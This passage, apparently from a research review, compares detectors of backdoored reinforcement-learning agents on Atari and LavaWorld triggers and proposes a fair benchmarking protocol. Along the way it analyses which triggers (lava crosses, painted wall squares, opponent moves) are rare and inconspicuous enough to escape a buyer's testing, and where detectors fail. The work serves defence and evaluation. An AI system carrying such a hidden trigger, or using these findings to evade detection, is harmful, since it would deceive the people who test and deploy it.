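| Signals from the attacker's phone | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Plan2Cleanse |
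| Lava cross, Parameterized LavaWorld | If the attacker can arrange hazards | Doubtful | Yes | Neuron counter |
| Lava cross, Randomized LavaWorld | If the attacker can arrange hazards | Partly | Yes | None |
| Room Trigger (three wall squares) | Yes, with paint | No | Yes | None |
| End Trigger (nine wall squares) | Yes, with more effort | Yes | Yes | None |
| Blocks that move with a car | If the attacker can steer them | Yes | In any single reading | None |

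The chance that a trigger appears during testing depends on how many episodes the buyer runs. Vyas and colleagues checked their agents on 1,000 episodes. In a test of that length, the Room Trigger would have a 99% chance of appearing at least once, the Randomized LavaWorld cross about 43%, and the End Trigger about 0.01%. In Parameterized LavaWorld, a cross would almost certainly appear if the earlier estimate that it occurs in 4% to 8% of episodes is right. Even then, the buyer might not notice the resulting failure among the agent's ordinary mistakes.

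Among the triggers used to test BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard and Plan2Cleanse, the opponents' moves come closest to meeting all three conditions, though some were conspicuous. Chen and colleagues designed some of the moves by hand, such as bending a particular limb, and sampled others at random.

Only the End Trigger meets all three conditions without a caveat about its rarity or appearance, and none of the five defences was tested against it. The evidence for the neuron counter is the most relevant, but the trigger used to test it may occur so often that a buyer's testing would reveal the backdoor.

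Using a physical trigger also adds noise. A camera will record painted squares in slightly different colours each time, which may affect both the policy and the detector. Guo and Huang added random noise to the observations and found that PolicyGuard worked well up to a magnitude of 0.2, but its performance dropped sharply beyond that. They acknowledge that all their tests were in simulators and that sensor noise could make the detector's scores less reliable.

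### What the existing comparisons can tell a buyer

Three of the papers test several defences on the same triggers, but those triggers are patches, textures, radio signals and opponents' moves. Yu and colleagues compare BehaviorGuard with seven other methods, including projection. Chen and colleagues also include projection in their Atari tests. None of these experiments includes the neuron counter, and none compares any two of BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard and Plan2Cleanse.

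The comparisons also suggest that the corner patch is too easy a test. STRIP, the image-blending method that outscored PolicyGuard on learned patch backdoors, also did well in Yu and colleagues' tests. With the trigger present, it restored the Breakout score to 444.6, close to the undefended agent's normal score of 445.3. It also restored most of the lost performance in Pong and all of it in Space Invaders.

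STRIP probably would not detect lava crosses as well as it detects patches, and the same could be true of newer defences that do well in these tests. A buyer worried about in-distribution triggers should therefore give little weight to small differences in Atari scores.

Results for the same defence also vary so much between papers that it is risky to compare different defences across papers. Projection, for example, kept 94% of the normal Breakout score in Chen and colleagues' experiments but 48% in Yu and colleagues'.

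### How to run a fair test

A fair comparison would require running all the detectors on the same policies and episodes. The three 2025 games with in-distribution triggers are a good starting point. Researchers should also train some policies in each game with an out-of-distribution trigger that causes the same misbehaviour. The difference in detection rates between the two trigger types would show how much harder in-distribution triggers are to detect.

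Training enough policies to test several per trigger looks feasible for small games. In plain LavaWorld, Ashcraft and colleagues analysed 60 clean and 60 backdoored policies with one network design, and 59 of each with another. Each policy took at most 5 million frames to train, compared with 60 million for each of Vyas and colleagues' agents. Randomized LavaWorld would take more training because most backdoored runs there fell short of the 95% target.

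Testing ten policies per trigger would give a reasonable estimate of the average detection rate. Plan2Cleanse's success rate in its hardest radio test had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If detection rates varied that much between policies, the estimate would have a standard error of about 6 points.

The networks should also vary in size. The plain LavaWorld networks have actor layers only 32 or 64 neurons wide, so the neuron counter's original thresholds of 1 to 80 would not suit them.

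Each backdoored policy needs a clean counterpart with the same network design and amount of training. Ashcraft and colleagues trained each backdoored LavaWorld policy on ten games in parallel, two of which contained the trigger. The clean policy should train on the same mix, but with the ordinary rewards in all ten games. If it trained on fewer games with the trigger, its neurons might respond unusually just because the trigger was less familiar.

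**Near-miss scenes** should differ from the trigger in one detail, such as the position of one lava square in a cross or the color of one square in a wall pattern. The next table gives the correct result for each kind of scene.

| Scene | Backdoored policy | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No alarm | No alarm |
| Near miss | Alarm only if the policy misbehaves | No alarm |
| Trigger | Alarm | No alarm |

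Alarms on the twin in the bottom row would mean that the detector responds to the scene rather than the backdoor. Alarms on near misses would mean the same if the policy behaved normally. Researchers should separately report episodes in which the agent never sees the trigger, which make up about a quarter of the triggered tests in Randomized LavaWorld.

Each detector's threshold should be fixed in advance so that all the detectors have the same false alarm rate, such as 1 in 1,000 clean episodes. For a detector that scores steps, researchers can take the highest score in each clean episode and set the threshold so that 1 in 1,000 of those scores exceeds it. Detectors that score individual steps can then be compared with those that score whole episodes.

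The calibration episodes should come from the suspect policy in the unmodified game, with natural triggers left in. With 10,000 episodes, about ten would exceed the threshold, so the true false alarm rate could easily be half or nearly twice the target. Researchers should therefore measure this rate again on separate clean episodes, without changing the threshold.

Researchers could give every defence the same 10,000 episodes, which Plan2Cleanse would use to search for triggers. They would then turn any trigger it found into a simple pattern detector and test that detector alongside the other defences. If the search failed, Plan2Cleanse would be scored as missing every triggered episode for that policy.

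Detectors should also have to beat a simple rule based on the task. A defender knows that a lava agent should never enter lava, so a rule could raise an alarm whenever the agent's next action would take it into lava. In Randomized LavaWorld, where policies almost never fail without the trigger, this rule would catch nearly every successful attack one step before the harm, with hardly any false alarms. Similar rules could flag an agent that reaches for the wrong object or a car that approaches the red circle.

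In these games, a detector would improve on the rule only if it raised the alarm earlier. The test should therefore also include a backdoor that no simple rule would catch, such as one that makes the agent switch to an equally short path.

The main result should be the share of triggered episodes in which the detector raises an alarm before the harm occurs. Researchers should also stop the agent at the first alarm and count how often this prevents the failure. The published scores for BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse combine the quality of the alarm with the quality of the replacement action. Using the same response for every detector would separate the two.
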